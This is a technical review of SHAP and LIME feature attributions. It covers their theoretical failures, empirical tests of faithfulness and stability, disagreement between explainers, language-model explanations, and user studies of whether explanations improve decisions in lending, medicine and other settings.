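Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient explanation from which nothing can be removed. The only such explanation here is "existing customer with a bad account record", so the outside score is irrelevant, yet SHAP gives it +0.125. SHAP can also give zero to a relevant feature. If the account record were good, the lender would approve the applicant, and "existing customer with a good account record" would be such an explanation, but SHAP would give zero to being an existing customer.

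SHAP credits the outside score because the background data includes new customers, for whom that score counts. This is defensible as a comparison with the background, but it would be false to tell the applicant that their outside score had counted in their favour.

The ranking of features can also be badly wrong. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example of a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four up, there is a model for which the attribution ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. These results show that such models exist, but they are little evidence of how often real models behave this way.

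*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the errors to the average outputs that SHAP puts into Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces those averages with 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. This gives the corrected scores in the table's last column, with zero for the outside score.

According to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, the corrected scores are at least as hard to compute as the old ones. They are also never negative, so they don't show which facts raised the model's output and which lowered it. And a set of facts counts as sufficient only if it guarantees the output for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no real person has.

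### Features that overlap or work together

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal filling-in is the right choice when features are correlated, because dropping a feature means intervening on the model's input. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most widely used software now uses marginal filling-in.

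Settling that question does not remove all the arbitrariness. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical features, such as utilisation this month and utilisation last month. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. A faithful ranking must put this month first for one model and last month first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking must order every pair of features, so it cannot leave these two tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases.

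Averaging attributions over many retrained models would partly solve this problem. It would show the lender that the two features are interchangeable, but it would not describe the particular model used to refuse the applicant.

Interactions cause a different problem, since SHAP has to split the toy lender's extra 0.40 between the two features that produce it together. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proposes reporting interactions separately. The refused applicant would then get 0.20 for the missed payment, 0.10 for high utilisation and 0.40 for the combination, compared with someone who has neither problem. These values match the lender's formula exactly. Separate reporting works less well for larger models, because 20 features form 190 pairs, and a random forest examined in the paper depended on combinations of many features at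 once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also recommends attributing predictions to groups of features. It proves that single-feature attributions fail even for very simple functions, so keeping a model simple does not make them reliable if its features interact.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, think these difficulties come from treating an explanation as a payout. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning. That advice seems right for a reader who sees only a list of numbers, but it is less persuasive for a developer who knows what the comparison is and can run the model to check it.

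### The model is not the world

Suppose a lender's model gives a short credit history a large attribution. Short histories may predict default only because many people who have them are young and have unstable incomes. A longer history would then lower an applicant's predicted risk of default without making them any more likely to repay.

*Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it to a different value would change the distribution of the real outcome, here repayment. It distinguishes this from being statistically associated with the outcome and from being useful for predicting it. An attribution measures none of these directly, since it describes the model's output. Many papers call the marginal version of SHAP "interventional SHAP", which can confuse readers on this point because the intervention changes only the numbers fed to the model and not the applicant's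 actual circumstances.

The difference matters even to someone who cares only about the score. In the toy formula, utilisation can fall while the other inputs stay the same. A real applicant might lower it by taking out another loan to pay off a credit card, and the new loan could change several other inputs.

### Do simpler models escape?

The impossibility theorem requires a flexible class of models, so SHAP may still work for simpler ones. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is additive, meaning it sums a separate function of each feature, marginal SHAP gives each feature exactly its function's value minus that function's average. This holds even when the features are correlated.

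However, both of the opening examples are additive, since they have only one feature. SHAP correctly gives the height of the curve at one point, but not its slope. In a linear model, the attribution is the slope multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Someone who knows the model is linear and knows the average can work out the slope, unless the applicant is exactly average, as in the first example. For other additive models, a developer can plot the attributions of many applicants and see the curve, as long as it doesn't change unexpectedly between the plotted points.

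In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the role of background knowledge precise. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible and keep those that agree with the prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows down what the remaining models could predict for a random sample of other inputs.

SHAP is provably uninformative if all the recipient knows is that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. For one input, SHAP depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. When features are continuous, a random sample of other people will share none of these values. A deep enough tree can isolate each of those people in a tiny region and predict anything for them without changing the SHAP values. The result also holds for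 additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, and for any finite number of explanations.

SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same is generally true of anchors and counterfactuals, but an anchor that holds for every matching input is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, as is a counterfactual that is certain to be the closest one. The rules in a partly interpretable model also hold for every matching input if they are sufficient explanations.

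Günther and colleagues regard being informative as a minimum requirement, which an explanation can meet while ruling out very little. Their negative results are also about certainty, and leave open whether many explanations could make some models much more probable than others, which is closer to how a developer reasons. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may not be serious.

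### What an attribution does establish

A nonzero exact marginal SHAP value proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because a feature the model ignores always gets zero. A lender that finds such a value for postcode therefore knows that its model uses postcode for some inputs, but these may not include the applicant in question, as with the outside credit score in the second lender's example.

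A zero attribution is harder to interpret because the model may still use the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose data all lie on a ring. The model's output varies with both features around the ring, but SHAP gives the first feature a value of zero at every point on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic inputs away from the ring, where the outputs can cancel the feature's effect.

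Bhattacharjee and colleagues also offer a simple fix for developers who want to drop useless features. Before computing SHAP, the developer shuffles each column of the data separately, which also produces unrealistic combinations of feature values. If a feature's exact attribution is zero for every combination that shuffling could produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. If the average size of its attributions is small, removing it has only a small effect. They prove a version of this for KernelSHAP that holds even if it estimates the true Shapley values badly.

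In the toy lender, a short credit history has an attribution of zero for all eight possible applicants, which justifies removing it from the model. The refused applicant's zero alone would not have justified this.

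## How faithful and stable are these explanations when tested?

Researchers have no correct explanation of a real black box to compare with, so they test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing the features that an explanation ranks as important and seeing how the model's output responds. To test stability, they rerun the explainer or change something that should make little difference, then check how much the explanation changes.

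### Deleting the top features

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the features it ranks highest should change the model's output more than deleting other features. Deleting a feature here means replacing its value with an average or a value from another case.

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used this test on models that predict whether medical supplies will travel by air or by truck or ship. Their data covered 5,964 shipments with 47 features each, and they averaged the results over six kinds of model.

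| Five features deleted | Average change in probability (replaced by averages) | Predictions reversed (replaced by averages) | Average change in probability (replaced by random real values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Ranked highest by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Chosen at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

The last column addresses a common weakness of deletion tests, that they create unrealistic inputs. Of the 47 features, 43 are yes/no facts, mostly about the destination country. About one shipment in eight goes to Nigeria, so replacing that feature with its average produces a shipment that is one-eighth bound for Nigeria. The model's output might then change because the input is strange rather than because the feature is important. Drawing replacement values from real shipments keeps every such feature at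 0 or 1, and the results were similar. However, as Balfaqih and Arief acknowledge, this can still mark one shipment as bound for two countries.

This is good evidence that SHAP and LIME found features the models rely on. But random deletion is a weak baseline because most of the 47 features hardly affect the models. The researchers also appear to have deleted the same five features for every shipment, so the test evaluates the overall ranking of features more than the explanation of any one prediction.

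Deletion tests can also favour an explainer that works the same way as the test. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports the change in output. One of their faithfulness scores, which runs from −1 to 1, uses much the same procedure. For cases that all the models predicted correctly, feature ablation averaged 0.81 to 0.94 on this score, KernelSHAP 0.28 to 0.57 and LIME −0.08 to 0.28, depending on how accurate the models were. The three methods were almost level on another score, which is measured by deleting features cumulatively in order of importance.

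LIME's faithfulness score was usually lower for cases that every model got wrong, while KernelSHAP's changed little. This matters for partly interpretable models because the cases their rules don't cover also tend to be hard to predict. But the evidence is indirect, since none of the models tested had rules, and the researchers explained only about five cases per class in each dataset.

### Are the sizes of the attributions right?

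An explanation can pass a deletion test by picking out important features, even if it gets their relative importance wrong. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, also tested the sizes of the attributions. They shifted one feature at a time by the same amount and compared the changes in output with the attributions. They used 16 models that predict Californian house prices and 27 that predict wine quality, all with errors within 15% of the best model's.

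| Test | House prices: SHAP | House prices: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature did not change the output more than the bottom feature | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Top two features did not change the output in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The attributions were therefore much better at separating the most important feature from the least important than at measuring how much more one feature matters than another. Spieker and colleagues also found that 26% to 33% of features with very low attributions still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

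Failing a test doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong. SHAP, for example, is not guaranteed to predict the effect of a small change in an input. But a lender who tells an applicant that the missed payment counted "twice as much" as high utilisation encourages the applicant to read the explanation as that kind of prediction.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and necessity

El Kacemi and colleagues describe two related tests that researchers often use for text models. Sufficiency tests whether the highest-ranked words alone reproduce the model's prediction, and comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when those words are removed.

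The same tests can be applied to the toy applicant. SHAP ranks the missed payment first. If the lender keeps only that fact and averages the others over the background data, the score is 0.55, 0.25 below the actual 0.80. If it removes only that fact, the score falls by 0.30, to 0.50. Keeping both problems gives exactly 0.80. A good sufficiency result is weaker than a sufficient explanation, which allows no exceptions.

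Comprehensiveness can penalise a correct explanation when features substitute for each other, because removing only one of them may change nothing.

The scores depend on the model as well as the explainer. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a language model to predict which human-rights articles a court case involves, and trained another version with a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. SHAP's sufficiency score got worse in all five training runs, while accuracy and measured fairness did not change reliably. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. The explainer was the same throughout, so the decline may only mean that the new model relied on more words.

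In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas. Their necessity score is the share of cases in which changing one feature reverses the prediction. For their sufficiency score, they copied a feature's value from a reference site to sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many switched to the reference site's prediction.

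They expected higher-ranked features to score higher on both necessity and sufficiency. But for two of their four models, the second-ranked feature was more necessary on average than the first, with both LIME and SHAP. SHAP's rankings matched the sufficiency scores for all four models. The researchers averaged each feature's scores across many sites, so a ranking that was correct for an unusual site could still fail the test.

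Both scores also count only reversed predictions, not how far the model's output moved. In the toy lender, removing either problem gets the applicant the loan, so both are fully necessary. Giving either problem to the approved applicants gets a third of them refused, so both are equally sufficient. The two problems therefore get the same scores, even though the missed payment adds more to the risk score.

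### Models with known answers

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by building a model with a known formula and checking whether the explainer recovers it. Balfaqih and Arief did a limited version of this by comparing their KernelSHAP values for a logistic regression with the exact values, which have a simple formula. The two differed by less than 0.000005.

This confirms that their code calculates SHAP values correctly, but the test is easy because they compared the values on a scale where the model adds up its features' effects, so there were no interactions to cause sampling error. Success on a simple formula is also weak evidence that the values would be accurate for a forest of 1,000 trees.

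There may be no single correct attribution even when the formula is known. For example, the toy lender's formula doesn't determine how to divide the 0.40 between the two problems.

### Rerunning the explainer and grouping ages

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), Patel measured how much explanations change when a developer groups a numerical feature into bins. He trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Without retraining it, he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their age group and explained the predictions for the same 120 people.

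Because both explainers use random samples, Patel also reran them on the original ages. SHAP ranked the features in nearly the same order between runs, with a typical rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. LIME's typical correlation was 0.944. The table shows how much grouping changed age's attribution, as a multiple of the typical change from rerunning the same explainer.

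| Age groups | SHAP | LIME | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

In every case, grouping changed SHAP's attributions more than rerunning did, even though it reversed few predictions. For LIME, the change clearly exceeded the rerun noise only with the widest groups. The rankings hardly changed, and the top three features typically stayed the same with both methods. A lender that lists the main reasons for a refusal would therefore be fairly safe from this problem, but one that quotes the size of each attribution would not.

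SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault. With three groups of equal width, the model receives an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Patel proves that KernelSHAP then gives the same explanation as it would for a person with that rounded age, compared with a background of people whose ages are also rounded. For a 40-year-old, it therefore explains how the model treats someone aged about 29. LIME may have changed less because its straight line smooths over the jumps between age groups, but the experiment couldn't confirm this.

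LIME's usual measure of surrogate fit didn't reveal the changes, because the surrogate typically accounted for about 54% of the weighted variation in the model's output whichever age groups Patel used. The corresponding check for SHAP, that the attributions add up to the output, always passes because SHAP is constructed that way. Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, since, as Patel points out, an explainer that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable.

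Pereira and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that LIME is steadier than KernelSHAP. When they changed inputs slightly, KernelSHAP's explanations changed much more than LIME's. In one group of accurate models, the average change was 1.36 on their scale for KernelSHAP and 0.18 for LIME. The number of samples may explain much of the difference between the studies. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation for datasets with an average of 93 features, while Patel's KernelSHAP used 1,500 for 12 features. With so few samples, KernelSHAP's explanations might have changed considerably even if the input had stayed the same. A developer should therefore first measure how much explanations vary when rerun on the same input, and use more samples if they vary a lot.

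### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna and colleagues named disagreement between explainers the "disagreement problem" in 2022. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction in a comparison of six methods on four tasks.

Later studies found a similar pattern, with better agreement on which features matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), Pratama and Tseng explained a model trained on 32,581 loan applications. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but their agreement on order was too weak to rule out chance. The overlap of eight is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model had only 17 inputs and two random lists of ten would share about six.

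When the drilling study used a random forest, LIME ranked one feature first in 48 of 101 cases, while SHAP ranked a different feature first in 55. A lender that gives applicants one main reason would often give a different one depending on which method it used.

SHAP and LIME sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Balfaqih and Arief explained the predictions for a shipment of 7,301 rapid test kits to Nigeria. For most of their models, SHAP gave the quantity a positive attribution and LIME gave it a negative coefficient. Both could be right, because a quantity can raise the output compared with the background shipments even if a slightly larger one would lower it. Pratama and Tseng averaged their rescaled SHAP and LIME values to get a consensus, but an average of the two measures neither effect.

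Disagreement between methods can still be a useful warning. *XALIGN* suggests that it may arise where the model's decision boundary is curved, features interact or data is scarce, and recommends examining those cases more closely. It treats agreement between TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as evidence that an explanation does not merely reflect the quirks of one method. That seems reasonable for agreement between LIME and SHAP, but agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP is much weaker evidence because both estimate Shapley values. Agreement can also be misleading. In the earlier example of 1 − |x|, LIME and SHAP both suggested the same false conclusion.

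### Same decisions, different explanations

A lender may have several models that make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the toy lender considers replacing its black box with

score = 0.10 + 0.30A + 0.35B

and keeps the refusal threshold at 0.50. Only applicants with both problems reach the threshold, so every decision stays the same. But with the original background, SHAP now gives 0.15 to the missed payment and 0.175 to high utilisation, which makes utilisation the main reason. Both explanations are faithful to their own models.

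In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions across 24 datasets and found that 35.4% of the pairs had SHAP rankings with a correlation below 0.5. The rankings generally agreed much better between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a collection of trees and a linear formula. Thackshanaramana also argues that more data would not remove this difference if features interact, because a linear formula cannot represent the interaction.

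Retraining the same kind of model can change the explanations too. In the freight study, Balfaqih and Arief compared the top five features across 20 training runs. They scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The average score was 0.80 and 0.76 for the two tree-based models, but only 0.38 for the smallest neural network. Between different kinds of model it was 0.44, roughly the score of two lists that share three of their five features. The models' average accuracies differed by less than four percentage points.

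Balfaqih and Arief attribute the disagreement to real differences between the models, because the top features did well in the deletion test. That result isn't enough to show this, since two different lists can both do well if they contain enough important features. Spieker and colleagues used a more direct test. When SHAP gave two models different top features, they checked whether each model responded more to its own top feature than to the other's. The check failed in 76% of cases for house prices and 66% for wine, about as often as with random attributions. They suspect that many of these differences came from the explainer, though their test again relied on small shifts.

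These tests are most useful to a developer who wants to find mistakes. Explanations are weak evidence in an adversarial audit, because whoever controls the model can make them look harmless.

### When the black box is a language model

A lender could also describe an applicant to a language model in words and ask it for the probability of default. Unlike a random forest, a language model can generate an explanation of its estimate, which researchers can compare with SHAP's.

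AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared SHAP with four open language models' own accounts of how they predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They used SHAP to work out whether higher values of each feature tended to raise a model's prediction, lower it or do neither, then asked the model to predict which. On average, the answers matched SHAP for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and on whether the researchers also asked for a reason, compared with about 33% for random answers.

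AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models judged features by their names, such as "profit" or "liabilities". This is reasonable evidence against treating the models' stated reasons as faithful explanations, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers asked about each feature in general, in a separate prompt, rather than about a prediction the model had just made. A model could also have taken the question to be about real bankruptcies instead of its own behaviour. The four models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters and predicted poorly, so the result may not hold for today's much more capable models.

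Language models can also introduce errors when they turn attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the top four attributions for a loan application and asked for a short explanation. In one case they checked, the model described three factors as increasing the risk when the attributions showed that they reduced it. The prompt included instructions for using the attributions, but the system had no step for checking the text afterwards. A lender could catch such errors by automatically comparing each factor and its direction in the text with the original attributions.

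### The cost of explaining long texts

SHAP is expensive for language models because every altered input requires another run. AlMarri and colleagues used a version that adds features one at a time in random order. With four orders, 21 features and five background examples, they estimate the cost of one explanation as

4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 runs

The study explained 250 cases for each combination of model and dataset, about 1.32 million runs in total. It estimates that KernelSHAP would have needed about five times as many.

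Long texts have far more features if each word counts as one. The median court document in the data that El Kacemi and colleagues used has 984 words. By the same formula, explaining one prediction for it would take 19,700 runs, each slower than a run on a short table. Four random orders would also give only a rough estimate for so many words.

Shortening the text reduces computation but changes what the explanation covers. About 80% of those court documents were too long for the legal language model, so El Kacemi and colleagues kept only the beginning and the end. An attribution can faithfully describe how the model used those parts, but it cannot show that a decisive fact was cut from the middle.

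Newer methods reduce the computation by sampling or by using larger units of text. AlMarri and colleagues describe TokenSHAP, a 2024 method that estimates the contributions of individual words or parts of words from random samples. Another method from that year divides a fixed prompt into segments and explains the segments instead. A lender could treat each paragraph of a long application as one feature, which would take far fewer runs but would not show which sentence mattered.

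*TabSHAP* (2026) does something similar for tables written out as text. It removes a field's name and value together and measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers change. This avoids inventing a replacement value, but the model may treat the missing field as information. The method limits how many combinations it samples but still needs many runs per case. The paper tests it on one 8-billion-parameter model and two datasets with few features, so its performance on large tables is unknown. It was not designed for long documents.

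## Do these explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation can lead a loan officer who reviews the black box's decisions to trust the model more, to understand what it did, or to decide correctly who should get a loan. One of these effects does not guarantee the others. An officer who trusts the model more will make worse decisions when it is wrong, and an officer who understands it well may still not know whether the applicant will repay.

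According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), user studies typically measure how well people do a task, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they trust and understand it. These measures often give conflicting results.

To isolate the explanation's effect, a study also needs a comparison group that sees only the prediction. If officers who see a prediction and an explanation do better than officers who see neither, the prediction alone might account for the whole improvement.

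### Warnings of low blood oxygen

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) reported an early favourable result. Its system, Prescience, predicts whether a patient under general anaesthetic will develop low blood oxygen. It was trained on 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. It displays each risk estimate alongside SHAP-style attributions for factors such as body mass index and the volume of each breath.

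Five anaesthesiologists estimated risks from recordings of past operations, with help from Prescience in about half of the cases. Each score below is the chance that a case that led to low oxygen was rated riskier than one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
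| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors' predictions improved considerably, but they always saw the risk estimate and the explanation together, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed. Prescience alone also predicted better than the doctors did with its help, and when they departed from its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. When a model is this much better than its users, even an uninformative explanation would improve their predictions if it persuaded them to follow the model more closely.

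The experiment did not measure whether the explanations helped doctors decide what to check first. They might have, because about 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls. Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Nearly nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in their field, but that hospitals still rarely use the prediction models at the bedside.

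### Data scientists who misread the plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether people who build models understand these explanations in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They set up six common problems in a model of US census incomes and watched 11 data scientists explore it. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a readable additive model with similar plots.

For one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user wrote, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Both checks relied on the same faulty data, so their agreement should not have reassured the user.

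Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. These figures combine users of SHAP and users of the additive model, but the SHAP users read their plots less accurately and found the work more demanding.

About half of those surveyed saw altered plots in which the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real plots, but were about as willing to deploy it. Participants with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about deploying it.

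### Advice that is sometimes wrong

People can misread a plot and still make the right decision, so researchers also need to measure the decisions themselves. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in most earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations, the AI alone did better than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have done best to copy it.

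Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks in which people and the AI could correct each other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this could be words highlighted by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

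People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence did better than people working alone or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, they were 89% accurate, compared with 82% for people working alone. People who also saw LIME's highlights were 88% accurate, which was not a significant difference, and explanations did not significantly improve results on the other two tasks either. Highlights chosen by an expert were not significantly better than LIME's, so LIME's inaccuracies were probably not the main problem.

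The averages combined two opposing effects. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong because they followed advice they should have rejected, which is called over-reliance. For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy on its mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

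They also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting bad advice helps only if the person can find the right answer. Even so, when an expert chose these highlights for the beer reviews, 70% of participants called the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

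These tasks may understate what an explanation can add. Participants could read the whole review in seconds, so the highlights gave them no new information. A loan officer facing dozens of columns of financial data might learn more from a list of the five that mattered most.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model's errors. The researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. Each clinician judged what had caused breathing failure in eight written patient cases, two without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

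The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays, which gave clinicians a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The biased predictions still made the clinicians much less accurate.

A smaller experiment also measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. The table compares the results with those for the clinicians and the beer reviews.

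| Task | People alone | With AI prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Breathing failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Breathing failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

In every row, the prediction changed accuracy more than the explanation did. The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost when using the biased model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore did not show that heatmaps reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, though a modest benefit remains possible.

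Heatmaps attribute a prediction to parts of an image and may be harder to interpret than a SHAP list for tabular data. If age had been one of the model's inputs, SHAP could have ranked it first, and a clinician might have found that more suspicious than a highlighted bone.

### Favourable results and newer meta-analyses

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), one of the more favourable recent analyses, re-examined two earlier experiments and found that all three kinds of explanation in one of them reliably helped people detect deceptive text. It also estimated that if explanations helped people make full use of the information in front of them, their performance could improve over seeing only the AI's prediction by roughly 10% in the deception task and 15% in a task about the sentiment of texts. Better explanations might therefore achieve more than current ones do.

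*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but all the AI's advice in that experiment was correct. Any explanation that persuaded people to follow the advice would therefore make them more accurate, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

Haag (2025) combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis of yes-or-no classification tasks, with attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals as explanations. People did better with explained AI advice, but the explanations were not the main reason, and the size of the benefit depended on the studies' risk of bias. Haag (2026), in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, compared explained advice with no advice using data from 4,589 participants, and with unexplained advice using data from 7,706. Explained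 advice was again associated with better performance on average.

The newer work makes it harder to claim that explanations never help. But the main concern from the older experiments remains, because explanations can improve decisions on average while making them worse when the AI is wrong.

Evidence on LIME and SHAP is less encouraging. The imaging review describes a randomised experiment in which 118 non-experts saw explanations from LIME, explanations from another attribution method, or counterfactual images. The counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with LIME and SHAP than with the raw data alone.

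### Turning attributions into prose

Many people cannot interpret a list of positive and negative numbers, so some developers give the list to a language model and ask it for a short explanation. In *From XAI to Stories*, 660 of these explanations averaged between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and plausibility.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such narratives are also useful. They trained a model to forecast one French household's weekly electricity use and computed SHAP values for 60 forecasts. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the narratives and stood in for human readers. These simulated readers always had the input data and SHAP values, so the table shows only what the narratives added.

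| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large a forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how changed inputs would affect a forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge errors in new forecasts after studying examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from distorted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

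Only the last difference was statistically significant. For that task, the researchers had changed the data on the household's recent electricity use so that it no longer matched the season. SHAP correctly described how the model used the distorted data, and the narratives made that description sound sensible. An explanation can therefore be faithful to the model and still make people less likely to notice that the prediction is unreliable.

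In a further test, some readers received a narrative about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text matters more than its content, but the evidence is only suggestive because the differences are small and the increase from the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

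The experiment is also only indirect evidence about people, because all the readers were language models. Neither of the two models used is among the strongest available in late 2026. The statistical uncertainty was large enough that narratives could have been useful in some of the first three tasks.

Narratives can also misreport the attributions. The loan narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited reversed the direction of three factors and omitted the most important factor, the size of the loan. The applicant had asked to borrow $92,000, a full year's income. The narrative was still fluent enough to "pass casual review".

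Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on general assumptions about credit, such as the idea that lending to new ventures is risky. That might explain one of the reversals, but it cannot explain why the model described a high income as increasing the risk. Besides checking directions, they recommend checking that a narrative mentions only the factors supplied and includes the largest. If a narrative fails, the lender can use a fixed template instead. They audited only one narrative from a small model, which shows why checks are needed but not how often such errors occur.

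Wrong explanations may have effects beyond the decision at hand. In a 2025 experiment by Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison, incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning and their knowledge of how to do the task, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants.

### Explanations for the cases without a rule

Nobody seems to have tested how people use LIME or SHAP on the cases that the rules in a partly interpretable model don't cover. Existing experiments suggest that over-reliance could be worse on these cases, because the black box tends to make more mistakes on them and the loan officer has no rule to fall back on.

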